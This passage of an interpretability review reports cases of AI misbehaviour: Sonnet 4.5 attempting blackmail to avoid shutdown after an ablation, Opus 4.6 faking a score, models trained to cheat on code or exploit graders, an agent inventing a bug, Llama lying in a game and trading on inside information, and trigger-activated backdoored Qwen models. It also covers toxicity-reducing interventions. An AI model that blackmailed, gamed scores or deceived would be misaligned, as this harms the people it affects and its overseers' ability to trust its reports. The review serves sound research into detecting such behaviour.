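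The vector for "spider" might have contained a little of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers did, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, so Claude seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer.

#### A small part of the activity with most of the effect

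Since there are more lens vectors than dimensions, almost any activity can be written as a combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for the best approximation that uses only a few, usually no more than 25, all with positive weights. They call the set of such combinations the J-space. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in Claude's activity.

They then asked whether this small share matters more than the rest. For 90 questions with an unspoken step, they found a direction for each question's intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activity over other prompts that implied the same concept. They split this direction into a J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder.

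| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held at its normal values | 6% |

Most of the information that distinguishes the concept is in the remainder, but the remainder has little effect on the answer unless it can first change the J-space. A probe trained on all of the activity could therefore rely mainly on information that matters little for this task.

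The swaps worked much better for some concepts than for others. In another test, the researchers applied the same swap to four questions about each concept, such as what a country's capital, language or continent is. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. The lens vectors for number words were only weakly present before the swap. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that the lens vectors don't match.

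### Used for one task and not for another

The clearest evidence that a concept's use depends on the task comes from an experiment with eight short passages in languages such as Spanish. Claude did one of four tasks with each passage. It named the language, answered a question that depended on the language, continued the passage, or said whether the passage switched languages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

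| Task | After the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" |
| Name a famous author in this language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Still detected |

An observer could read the language in every case, but only the first two answers depended on what the lens was reading. Claude must have used some information about the language to continue in Spanish. That information could have come from the passage, which the researchers did not change, or from activity outside the two lens vectors.

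A second experiment rules out the first of these possibilities, because the swap covered every position. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the lens while Claude did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move its line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed one answer from "46" to "65". The lens therefore didn't show information that Claude was using during the first task.

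The role of a concept can also differ between layers. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggested a test that psychologists use to separate deliberate control from automatic responses. Claude read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then had to name the country in one task and a different country in the other. Removing the lens vector for "France" in the later middle layers made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in the earlier middle layers left Claude able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector for a different country instead had a much smaller effect. If Claude had only been asked to name the country, the early activity would have seemed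 to do nothing.

### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, over a range of layers, to find out which abilities depend on the J-space as a whole. They kept the directions for Claude's ten most likely output words, so that the removal wouldn't just stop Claude from saying its answer.

Even the heaviest version of this ablation hardly affected answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. The ablated model did worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, trivia questions and sonnets. On ordinary text, most predictions changed much less than on the multi-step questions.

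Most of the tasks on which Claude still did well after the ablation involve choosing or copying an answer, and many of those on which it did worse involve composing one. The ablation might therefore have damaged Claude's ability to produce words it planned to say later. Results on school maths problems are evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. The ablation reduced Claude's performance much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though writing out the working takes many more words. We would expect this if Claude could write down intermediate results instead of holding them in the J-space.

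The researchers call the surviving tasks automatic, but they have no rule for predicting which tasks will survive. Performance on trivia questions dropped, even though these seem to need only one step of recall.

#### Attention heads that carry the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to select the 1 per cent of middle-layer heads that copy lens directions most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. They then removed these heads by setting their outputs to zero. In one test, they added a concept to Claude's activity and asked it to report any thought it detected. Removing the heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. In ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed Claude's most likely next word at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for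 the random heads. This supports a functional claim about the heads as a group, because the researchers selected them for a specific operation and compared the effect of removing them with that of removing matched controls.

An appendix gives much weaker evidence about individual attention heads. One head attends from British spellings such as "colour" to the names of nearby Commonwealth countries. Seen through the lens, its output weights favour words such as "Australian" and "Canadian". The researchers suggest that the head uses spelling to work out a speaker's nationality. They didn't test this by altering the head, so it remains a hypothesis based on the head's attention and word lists.

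### What the safety audits tested

The lens could help detect when a model recognises a safety test or plans to deceive someone but doesn't write this down. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on several such cases but intervened in only some of them.

| Case | Words in the lens | Evidence beyond the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 has a chance to blackmail an executive | fake, fictional, leverage | Removed words about testing |
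| Opus 4.5 receives fabricated search results | fake, injection, fraud | None |
| Opus 4.6 edits a score file to fake an improvement | manipulation, realistic | None |
| A model trained to cheat on coding tasks | fake, secretly, trick | Comparison with a model without this training |
| A model trained to exploit biases in the system that grades it | reward, bias | Comparison with a model without this training |
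| Haiku 4.5 trained to reflect on ethical principles | ethical, honestly, truth | Removed words about ethics and reflection |

In the blackmail case, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. The intact model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", explicit mentions of a test fell to 3 per cent, and Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7 per cent.

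Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he points out that removing these directions could simply stop the model from writing words such as "test". Each word a model writes affects what it writes next, so a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may go on to behave differently. Nanda still expects some of the effect to be real. Removing equally strong but unrelated directions would show how much any disturbance increases blackmail, but it wouldn't settle his objection. To settle it, researchers would have to block the words in the output while leaving the internal activity alone.

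Even if the ablation works as intended, it shows only that recognising the test contributed to Sonnet's good behaviour. In 167 of the 180 runs with the ablation, Sonnet still didn't attempt blackmail, and it often gave ethical reasons.

#### Claims that rest on reading alone

Opus 4.5 ignored the fabricated search results and invented some of its own. Because the lens showed "fake" and "injection", the researchers concluded that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it and had left the results out for that reason. The readout supports the claim that the model recognised the attempt, but the researchers didn't test the causal claim by changing the activity. The same applies to Opus 4.6 and the score file, where "manipulation" might reflect an intention to deceive or just describe what the model was doing.

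The comparisons with other models are more informative, because they show that the lens doesn't produce these words for every model. At the start of replies to 40 ordinary coding requests, words about deception were common in the model trained to cheat and almost absent from the comparison model. But they were already common after an early stage of training, when the model had only read documents about cheating and hadn't yet practised it, so they may partly reflect a topic it had learned about. Nanda raises a related concern about the model trained to exploit its graders, because narrow training can make a model represent the subject of that training all the time. In that model, the Jacobian lens found "reward" and "bias" even when a prompt asked for 17 times 23, while the logit lens found neither word. The Jacobian lens is therefore promising for detecting such training, but these results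 don't show that the model uses these concepts when it answers.

#### An audit with a better control

The last case in the table gives stronger evidence of use. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. The model wrote a progress report, and a grader scored it from 0 if it admitted that the bug was invented to 1 if it presented the bug as real.

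Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions of 176 words about ethics and reflection in the trained model raised the score back to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25, so it didn't make models dishonest in general. The evidence was weaker on a second test, where the model was instructed to deceive a user. Removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48.

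### Outside reviews and attempts to replicate

Gurnee and colleagues took many of their tests from global workspace theory, according to which humans have conscious access to information when many parts of the brain can use it at once. Dehaene and colleagues, whose research helped develop that theory, regard the J-space as a close functional analogue and the swaps as an experiment that neuroscientists can only dream of. The swaps test whether later processing responds to what the experimenter reads, and so address the problem that neuroscientists faced with brain scans.

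In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that Claude can report these representations and reason with them. They are less sure that the representations form a single system. The lens selects directions for their effects on output, so we should expect them to have unusually large effects inside the model too. Different concepts could have those effects through separate mechanisms. The selection also matters when comparing the J-space with the remainder, because only the J-space was selected for influence.

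Nanda is convinced by the evidence that models store intermediate results in a shared space, but thinks the lens only approximates that space. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them. Errors in the lens vectors matter more in interventions, because an ablation may remove only part of a concept and steering adds the vector's error along with the concept.

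Nanda and two colleagues built the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts. Their results were mixed:

- The tests with several languages and with misspelled words replicated.
- Swapping concepts changed what Qwen reported, but the effect was weak.
- On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.
- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed.

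The third result matters most for claims about use. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are similar, swapping "France" may partly swap the answer too. Nanda thinks the questions given to Qwen were too easy for the results to distinguish between the two explanations, and that the failures could be due to experimental mistakes or a less capable model. The evidence that intermediate concepts have their own effect on the answer therefore comes mainly from the experiments on Claude.

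The team also found several Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. Steering Qwen by subtracting these tokens' directions made it less likely to recognise puns and rhymes, which Nanda calls decent but preliminary evidence of a causal role. Removing the directions, a more direct test, had little effect, so it is still unclear whether Qwen uses these tokens to interpret the sentences.

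#### Common words and the GPT-2 test

A word can also score highly because it is common. Nanda suspects that this contributes to the English words that appear when Claude works in other languages. Common tokens may have larger unembedding vectors, so their scores vary more and reach the top of the list more often. In an informal analysis of GPT-2, the model's final step added a fixed amount to each token's score, and this amount tended to be larger for common tokens (it had a correlation of about 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency). This bias also affects the logit lens. Comparing readouts across prompts or models removes much of it, so word frequency is unlikely to explain why "secretly" appeared in one model and not in another.

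The same analysis found that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering GPT-2's next word in all 11 layers tested in the small model and in 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is minor evidence against the Jacobian lens, because Gurnee and colleagues had found it worse at next-word prediction in Claude too. It is more surprising that the Jacobian lens also did worse on GPT-2 for words up to five positions later, since it averages over later positions. But the larger of the two models has only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The analysis also didn't test whether the Jacobian lens could find unspoken intermediate steps or whether changing its directions would alter the model's answers.

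## Toxic language: heads chosen by their words, then altered

A vocabulary projection should work best for toxic language. It lists the words a component directly makes more likely, and much abusive text is abusive because of its words. A late head that raises the logit of "idiot" is already producing a small part of the behaviour, whereas a head that favours digits may have nothing to do with adding them up.

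Even so, text can be toxic without containing any word that would appear in a list of insults. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave human raters this example of toxic text: "Women should obey their husbands because it is their natural role."

Several teams have selected heads or neurons by the toxic words read from them, then altered those components. Toxicity usually falls, but many of these interventions would reduce it even if the component normally contributed little to it.

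### Inverting heads in Mistral 7B

*Head Pursuit* tested its selection method on Mistral 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The experiment used two sets of prompts. RealToxicityPrompts consists of text from the web, and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) consists of test cases that researchers wrote to provoke harmful responses. The procedure had four steps:

1. Collect Mistral's responses and have another model, Llama 3.1, extract the toxic words.
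2. Set some of these words aside, and use the rest to rank the heads by matching pursuit.
3. Reverse the sign of the 8, 16 or 32 highest-ranked heads' outputs.
4. Count the responses that a separate classifier judges toxic, and count how often the words from step 2 that were set aside appear.

In the table, 1 is the level in the unaltered model. The figures for random heads are medians over ten sets, each with the same number of heads from the same layers.

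| Prompts | Heads inverted | Toxic responses, matching pursuit | Toxic responses, logit lens | Toxic responses, random heads | Held-out toxic words, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
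| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Inverting the 32 chosen heads halved the number of toxic responses on TET and cut it by a third on RealToxicityPrompts. Held-out toxic words also appeared less often, which shows that the heads influenced more than the words used to choose them. Inverting heads chosen with the logit lens worked nearly as well in several rows, although the logit lens had failed to find heads specific to country names. This fits with toxic language being an easy case.

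Inverting 32 random heads raised the number of toxic responses on RealToxicityPrompts. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) suggests that, because the random sets exclude the chosen heads, they may disrupt heads that keep the text civil. But the middle half of the random sets ranged from 1.00 to 1.22, and toxic responses did not increase on TET, so the rise may not need a special explanation.

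The prompts also make the result harder to interpret. The researchers introduced each text from RealToxicityPrompts with an instruction to complete it but not to "say anything nice". Some of the chosen heads might help Mistral follow that instruction, in which case inverting them would make its output less toxic by making it less likely to comply. The TET prompts had no such instruction, so this can't explain the larger effect there.

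#### Inversion subtracts the output twice

Removing a head subtracts its output *o* from the residual stream. Inverting it replaces *o* with −*o*, which changes the stream by −2*o*. If the rest of the model responded in proportion, removing the heads would have half the effect of inverting them, so a reduction of a third would shrink to about a sixth.

The gap can be much larger when there is a backup. In the imaginary case described earlier, removing a head that adds 2.0 to the logit of "idiot" lowers the logit by only 0.5, because a later head then adds 1.5. If the later head can't add more than that, inverting the first head lowers the logit by 2.5, from 2.0 to −0.5, which is five times the effect of removal.

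The experiment therefore shows that inverting these heads is an effective way to reduce toxic language, but it doesn't show how much toxicity they normally cause. The reduction is some evidence that the heads promote toxicity. Matching pursuit ignores signs, so it could have selected heads that suppress insults, and inverting those should have increased toxicity.

Both measures in this experiment concern toxicity, so they don't show whether Mistral's writing got worse. A parallel experiment on LLaVA, which adds image input to Mistral 7B, did measure quality. After the researchers inverted 16 heads chosen for colour words, LLaVA's captions contained 82 per cent fewer colour words and kept 91 per cent of their quality score. The caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink". Inversion can therefore be selective, and it may have been for toxicity as well.

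To measure what the heads normally contribute, researchers would need to set the same 8, 16 or 32 heads to their average outputs, compare the results with those for the same random sets, and check fluency and performance on polite tasks. Even then, the results would apply only to the group. The smallest group tested had eight heads, so the existing results don't show that any particular head in Mistral is toxic.

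### Heads chosen with trained lenses

Pettyjohn and colleagues do single out a particular head. Their method extends one that Pettyjohn applied to GPT-2 Small in an earlier paper, *Mind Your Manners*. That paper translated each head's output on 500 toxic prompts into its 50 highest-scoring words and counted how many were in a dictionary of toxic words. It then took the head with the highest count, combined the unembedding vectors of its toxic words into one direction, and subtracted a multiple of that direction from the head's output.

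This reduced toxicity by 29.1 per cent and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 5.2 per cent. The model collapsed when Pettyjohn built the direction from the dictionary instead of the head's own words, so the choice of direction clearly matters. Without a reported comparison with random heads, we can't tell whether the choice of head does too.

The newer study applied the same ranking to Llama 3 8B, using 200 toxic prompts. Five of the model's 1,024 heads accounted for about 35 per cent of all the toxic words found. Head 24 in layer 23 accounted for 12.4 per cent, and it ranked first with three types of trained lens in each of three training runs. That is only about six toxic words in the head's top 50 on an average prompt. Pettyjohn and colleagues also acknowledge that a dictionary-based count is biased towards explicit abuse.

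They then tested the 15 highest-ranked heads for each lens in two ways, by setting the heads' outputs to zero and by subtracting a toxic direction.

| Lens that chose the heads | Share of toxic words in the top five heads | Change in toxicity after removing 15 heads | Change in toxicity after subtracting the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniLens, default training | 35% | −16.7% | −17.6% |
| OmniLens, cheaper training | 20% | +0.4% | −27.8% |
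| Unrestricted trained lens | 19% | −0.8% | −23.3% |
| Logit lens | 16% | −7.3% | −17.7% |
| None (random heads) | – | +5.2% | – |

Removing the heads that the default lens chose reduced toxicity and raised perplexity only slightly, from 9.7 to 9.9. Removing random heads did not reduce toxicity. This is better evidence of use than an inversion, because removal takes away only what the heads were contributing. But removing the heads chosen by two other lenses made no visible difference. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 prompts, and the researchers treat gaps of a few points as noise, so the 16.7 per cent result needs to be replicated.

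The method identifies head 24 in layer 23 most consistently. This head ranked first with all four lenses, so it was in all four sets of 15, but the table shows that removing two of those sets left toxicity almost unchanged. Removing the other heads in those two sets might have offset the effect of removing this one, or a backup might have taken over. To find out whether the head itself affects toxicity, researchers could remove it alone, on many more prompts, and compare the result with the effect of removing each of the other 31 heads in its layer. If toxicity did not change, they could repeat the test with likely backups held at their normal outputs.

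The subtraction column tests the attention output of whole layers rather than individual heads, because the researchers subtracted the direction from all of that output in every layer that contained a chosen head (7 to 11 of the 32 layers). Subtraction had the largest effect in the layers chosen by the lower-compute version of OmniLens, even though removing the heads that version chose brought no benefit. Pettyjohn and colleagues write that intervening on random heads increased toxicity, but their only figures for random heads are for removal.

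#### A larger model and other components

In Llama 3.3 70B, the five highest-ranked heads held only about 10 per cent of the toxic words, and removing the 15 highest-ranked heads worked no better than removing random ones. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that removal works only if a few heads hold enough of the signal. They call this explanation observational because they didn't vary the concentration. The 15 heads were also a smaller share of the model, about 0.3 per cent of all its heads compared with 1.5 per cent in the 8B model. With only 40 prompts, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

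The researchers also compared six places to read and alter a model, including the inputs and outputs of attention layers and feed-forward blocks. At each place, they subtracted a toxic direction as strongly as they could without raising perplexity by more than 10 per cent. In the 8B model, the outputs of the feed-forward blocks contained the fewest toxic words, but altering them reduced toxicity the most, by 34 per cent, about three times as much as the original method, which alters only heads. The inputs to the same blocks ranked high for toxic words, yet altering them made the model more toxic.

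Across the six places, the rank correlation between how much toxicity the lens detected and how much the intervention removed was −0.43. With only six places, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 40 per cent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that influence falls as readability rises, but it does count against assuming that the two rise together. The best place to intervene also varied between models. Altering the input to attention layers worked best in GPT-2 but did almost nothing in the 8B model.

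### Subtracting a direction can work where nothing toxic was written

Like adding a vector in steering, subtracting a fixed vector α*d* has the same effect whichever of a layer's heads the researcher chooses. If no later component responds, the logit of a word with unembedding vector *w* changes by

−α (*d* · *w*) / *s*

where *s* is the scale of the final stream. This change doesn't depend on what the chosen head wrote. When researchers build *d* from the unembedding vectors of toxic words, *d* · *w* is large for those words by construction. Subtracting *d* near the end of the model therefore works much like a penalty on the words themselves.

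Comparing the chosen head with a random one from the same layer would therefore not help. To learn about a particular head, a researcher has to remove only what that head writes along *d*.

The choice of layer matters. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) removed toxic directions from Mistral 7B one layer at a time. Removing them from early or middle layers hardly changed toxicity. Removing them from the last layer worked slightly better than spreading smaller corrections over several layers. We would expect these results if the intervention mostly acts on words the model is already about to write.

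The choice of direction also matters. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) found that removing a toxic subspace (a set of directions) was more effective than removing a random subspace of the same size. This makes it unlikely that any disturbance of that size would work as well, but it doesn't show which components wrote the toxic information.

#### Steering heads and removing them

Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Llama 3 8B. They selected 36 heads either by the accuracy of a toxicity probe or by a score called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Despite the score's name, they estimate it from recorded activity, without any intervention. They use a linear model that predicts whether the text is toxic, and try to account for influences that all the heads share, such as the topic. They don't claim that the score fully identifies causes.

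One experiment steered the selected heads away from toxic text, and another set their outputs to zero. The unaltered model had an average toxicity score of 0.250.

| How the 36 heads were chosen | Toxicity after steering | Toxicity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.245 | – |
| Probe accuracy | 0.204 | 0.239 |
| Necessity and sufficiency score | 0.173 | 0.209 |

Steering the heads whose probes were accurate reduced toxicity by 18 per cent, but removing them reduced it by only 4 per cent and more than doubled perplexity. Removing only the first 12 slightly increased toxicity. The heads selected by probe accuracy were useful for controlling toxic language but contributed little to producing it.

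The heads with high necessity and sufficiency scores did better on both tests. Removing the top six reduced toxicity by 6.9 per cent without raising perplexity, which is decent evidence that the model was using them. Removing all 36 reduced toxicity by 16.4 per cent but raised perplexity by about a quarter. Both results would be more convincing with a comparison in which random heads were removed.

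Steering random heads had almost no effect, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that the choice of head is irrelevant, because the steering also differed from head to head. Wang and colleagues gave each head its own direction and pushed harder on heads whose activity differed more between toxic and polite text. A random head usually received a worse direction and a weaker push.

A concept might also be both easier to read and easier to control because the model has learned it more thoroughly. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B with 0 to 25 per cent of the data taken from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Toxicity probes on the model's heads were about one percentage point more accurate on average with 25 per cent 4chan data than with none, and more heads had very accurate probes. The model's text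 became more toxic as the share of 4chan data increased. But after the researchers steered 30 heads, models trained on some toxic data were less toxic than the model trained on none. A head in such a model could be highly readable and easy to steer even if the model's toxicity depended mostly on other components.

### The dispute over toxic neurons

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to the neurons in feed-forward blocks. The output of a block is a sum with one term per neuron:

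block output = Σ_i m_i v_i

Here v_i is neuron *i*'s fixed vector, and m_i is the neuron's activity on the current input. Multiplying v_i by the unembedding gives a word list that is the same on every prompt. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium by training a toxicity probe and finding the neurons whose vectors were closest to the probe's direction. The word list for one of them, neuron 771 in layer 12, includes "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense".

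Lee and colleagues studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, makes a model less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. After DPO on about 6,000 pairs, GPT-2's average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons' vectors had barely changed, but the neurons had become less active. The researchers concluded that DPO had made many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together moved the residual stream away from the region that activates the toxic neurons.

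They supported this account with two interventions:

- Subtracting the vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 lowered the original model's toxicity to 0.305. But the researchers subtracted it from the stream at the last layer, several layers after the neuron, so the result shows what the direction does and not what the neuron contributes.
- Multiplying the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten raised the DPO-trained model's toxicity to 0.458, about where it had been before training. This shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text. Like inverting a head, it pushes a component far outside its normal range, so it doesn't show that quieter neurons were the reason for DPO's success.

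#### How much of the effect the neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). Andrew Lee worked on both studies, so the later one is a revision as well as a criticism. The researchers set only the toxic neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

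They chose the neurons in two ways. In the first, they counted a neuron as toxic if any of its ten highest-scoring tokens was toxic. In the second, they took the 256 neurons closest to the probe's direction.

| Model | Neurons chosen by their words | Share of DPO's effect | Share for 256 neurons chosen with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
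| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

The toxic neurons account for about a fifth to a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 Medium, where Lee and colleagues found them. In the three newer models, the neurons with toxic word lists account for 2 per cent or less.

A word list can mislead because it omits the sign of the neuron's activity. Modern activation functions allow small negative values, and about 87 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 Medium have them. A neuron with insults at the top of its list makes those insults *less* likely when its activity is negative. A neuron whose vector points away from the toxic direction can reduce toxicity by becoming more active, but searching the top of its list for toxic words would miss it.

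Yang and colleagues found that DPO changed the activity of neurons throughout each model. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons wrote less along the toxic direction afterwards, and the others wrote more. When the researchers set all the neurons that wrote less to their post-DPO activity, toxicity fell below the DPO-trained model's level in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, and came close to it in Llama and Gemma. This confirms that the change is widely distributed. It is less useful as an explanation, because the researchers picked these neurons for having moved in the right direction, and the group includes more than half of all neurons.

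The patching result is strong evidence that quieting a few toxic neurons is not sufficient for most of DPO's effect. Quieting them could still be necessary if it works only in combination with DPO's other changes. To test this, researchers could start from the DPO-trained model, restore the toxic neurons' original activity without amplifying it, and measure how much toxicity returns.

Neither study shows how much toxicity a neuron such as 770 in layer 19 causes in the original model, which is a separate question from what DPO changed. Researchers could find out by setting that neuron to its average activity on ordinary text and comparing the effect with that of doing the same to random neurons in its layer.

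## Deception and misalignment: behaviour that no word list marks

A lie can consist entirely of ordinary words, whereas an insult usually contains words that a researcher can search for. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which each player secretly belongs to one of two teams. In one version, Llama 3.3 70B was the hidden leader of the slugs and told the other players "I am a Snail", which was a lie only because of the role the model had received.

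A word list can therefore miss the components that contribute to a lie, or pick out the wrong ones. A component that promotes the words "lie" and "deceive" might help a model to lie, but it might also help the model to recognise someone else's lie, summarise a spy novel or decide to tell the truth.

DeLeeuw and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for deception in language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few out of many thousands of directions, called features. Another language model then labels each feature. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the model's lies, and only one, about secrecy, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model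 from mentioning bananas, so the method could control a topic.

The labels may describe features that respond to texts *about* deception. But the study is small and preliminary, and the game gives models such a strong reason to lie that the study could easily have missed a modest effect on their tendency to lie.

In a second test, a Llama model had the chance to trade on inside information. Feature activity differed clearly between cases where it made the trade and cases where it refused. The features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data", which nobody searching for misconduct would have chosen. These features may also reflect differences in wording between the two groups.

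### Word clusters in the output matrix

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes a safety audit based entirely on reading. It doesn't even require running the model. The audit applies singular value decomposition to the unembedding, written here with one row per token:

W = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the final residual stream, and the matching column of U gives every token a score for that direction. If the final stream points in that direction, the model favours the highest-scoring tokens. Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for the first 30 directions in three open models.

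In GPT-OSS-120B, many of the lists had a clear theme, such as punctuation or software terms. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several lists contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to publish, mixed with words from unrelated languages and subjects. These lists appeared in both the original model and the version trained to follow instructions. Miyashita concludes that the problem began in the original training data and that later alignment training did not remove it. He calls on developers to run this analysis before every release, and on regulators to consider it as a basis for auditing training data.

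The analysis shows that the offensive tokens' vectors have something in common, probably because the words were frequent in the training text. This could help someone decide which data to inspect, although other researchers would have to ask Miyashita for the Qwen lists to assess them.

A word list can't show how a model behaves. Whether Qwen writes the listed words depends on how often its final stream points in the corresponding directions, which Miyashita did not measure. Miyashita leaves the relationship between the lists and behaviour to future work.

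In Miyashita's results for Gemma 2 2B, the strongest direction favours spellings from before the nineteenth century, when printers used a long *s* that looks like an *f*, as in "itfelf" and "Monfieur". Its singular value is nearly four times as large as the next one, but this does not show that Gemma tends to write such spellings. The sign of a singular direction is also arbitrary, as with the directions inside a head. Miyashita listed only one end of each direction, and the final stream might usually point towards the other.

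Behaviour can also change while the matrix stays the same. Miyashita found almost identical lists in Gemma before and after instruction training, although that training changes how a model responds to nearly every request. Researchers have also made models give harmful advice by training only their attention and feed-forward weights. The audit would return exactly the same lists before and after that training.

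### Hidden behaviour and the logit lens

A model's activity can reveal more than its output matrix, because the activity changes with training and with the prompt. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) applied the logit lens to three versions of Qwen3 14B that had learned to misbehave. They ran each version and the original model on ordinary prompts, averaged the difference in activity at the last prompt token, and projected the average onto the vocabulary. They counted how many of the top 100 tokens matched a list of words related to the behaviour.

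| What the model learned from | What it went on to do | Related words in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming former German cities in response to numbers | Bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history | 12 |
| Adding poison to fish recipes | Give harmful advice when a prompt mentions the sea | 0 |
| Giving false answers to trivia questions | Give false answers under certain system prompts | 0 |

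The figures are for layer 32 of 40, where the readout was clearest. An auditor who relied on this readout would have cleared the second and third models.

The lens could read the fish model's behaviour on prompts like those used in its training, where 10 of the top 100 tokens concerned fish or poison. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore think that the behaviour was inactive on ordinary prompts because the model had learned to show it only after a trigger. The models' responses support this. The fish model gave harmful responses to 8.8 per cent of prompts about the sea and 2.9 per cent of others. For the model trained on false answers, the rate was 24.7 per cent with the trigger and 0.7 per cent without it.

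The results of a steering test were consistent with the lens's. The researchers added each model's difference in activity back into that model and asked it 12 questions about its own behaviour. The German model described its behaviour on three more questions than before, while the other two did so on fewer. The lens's zeros were therefore probably accurate about what was active on those prompts, but they would still mislead an auditor, who doesn't know the trigger.

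The choice of words to look for is a further problem with the model that gives false answers. Its training included answers such as "Paris" for the capital of Latvia. To give that answer, a model has to promote "Paris", but it doesn't have to promote "false" or "lie".

Even the positive result was only partly informative, because the lens revealed the topic but not the misconduct. The matching tokens included "Germany", "Deutschland" and "GmbH", which would fit a model that helps German companies as well as one that praises the German empire.

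#### Readable traces of training

The evidence that reading can help an auditor get started is stronger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 finetuned models with their originals. The researchers averaged the difference in activity over the first few tokens of 10,000 random texts, then translated it into words and used it to steer the models' output. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the texts had nothing to do with finance.

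The researchers gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. This agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Removing the difference made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, so the models were using what the researchers had read.

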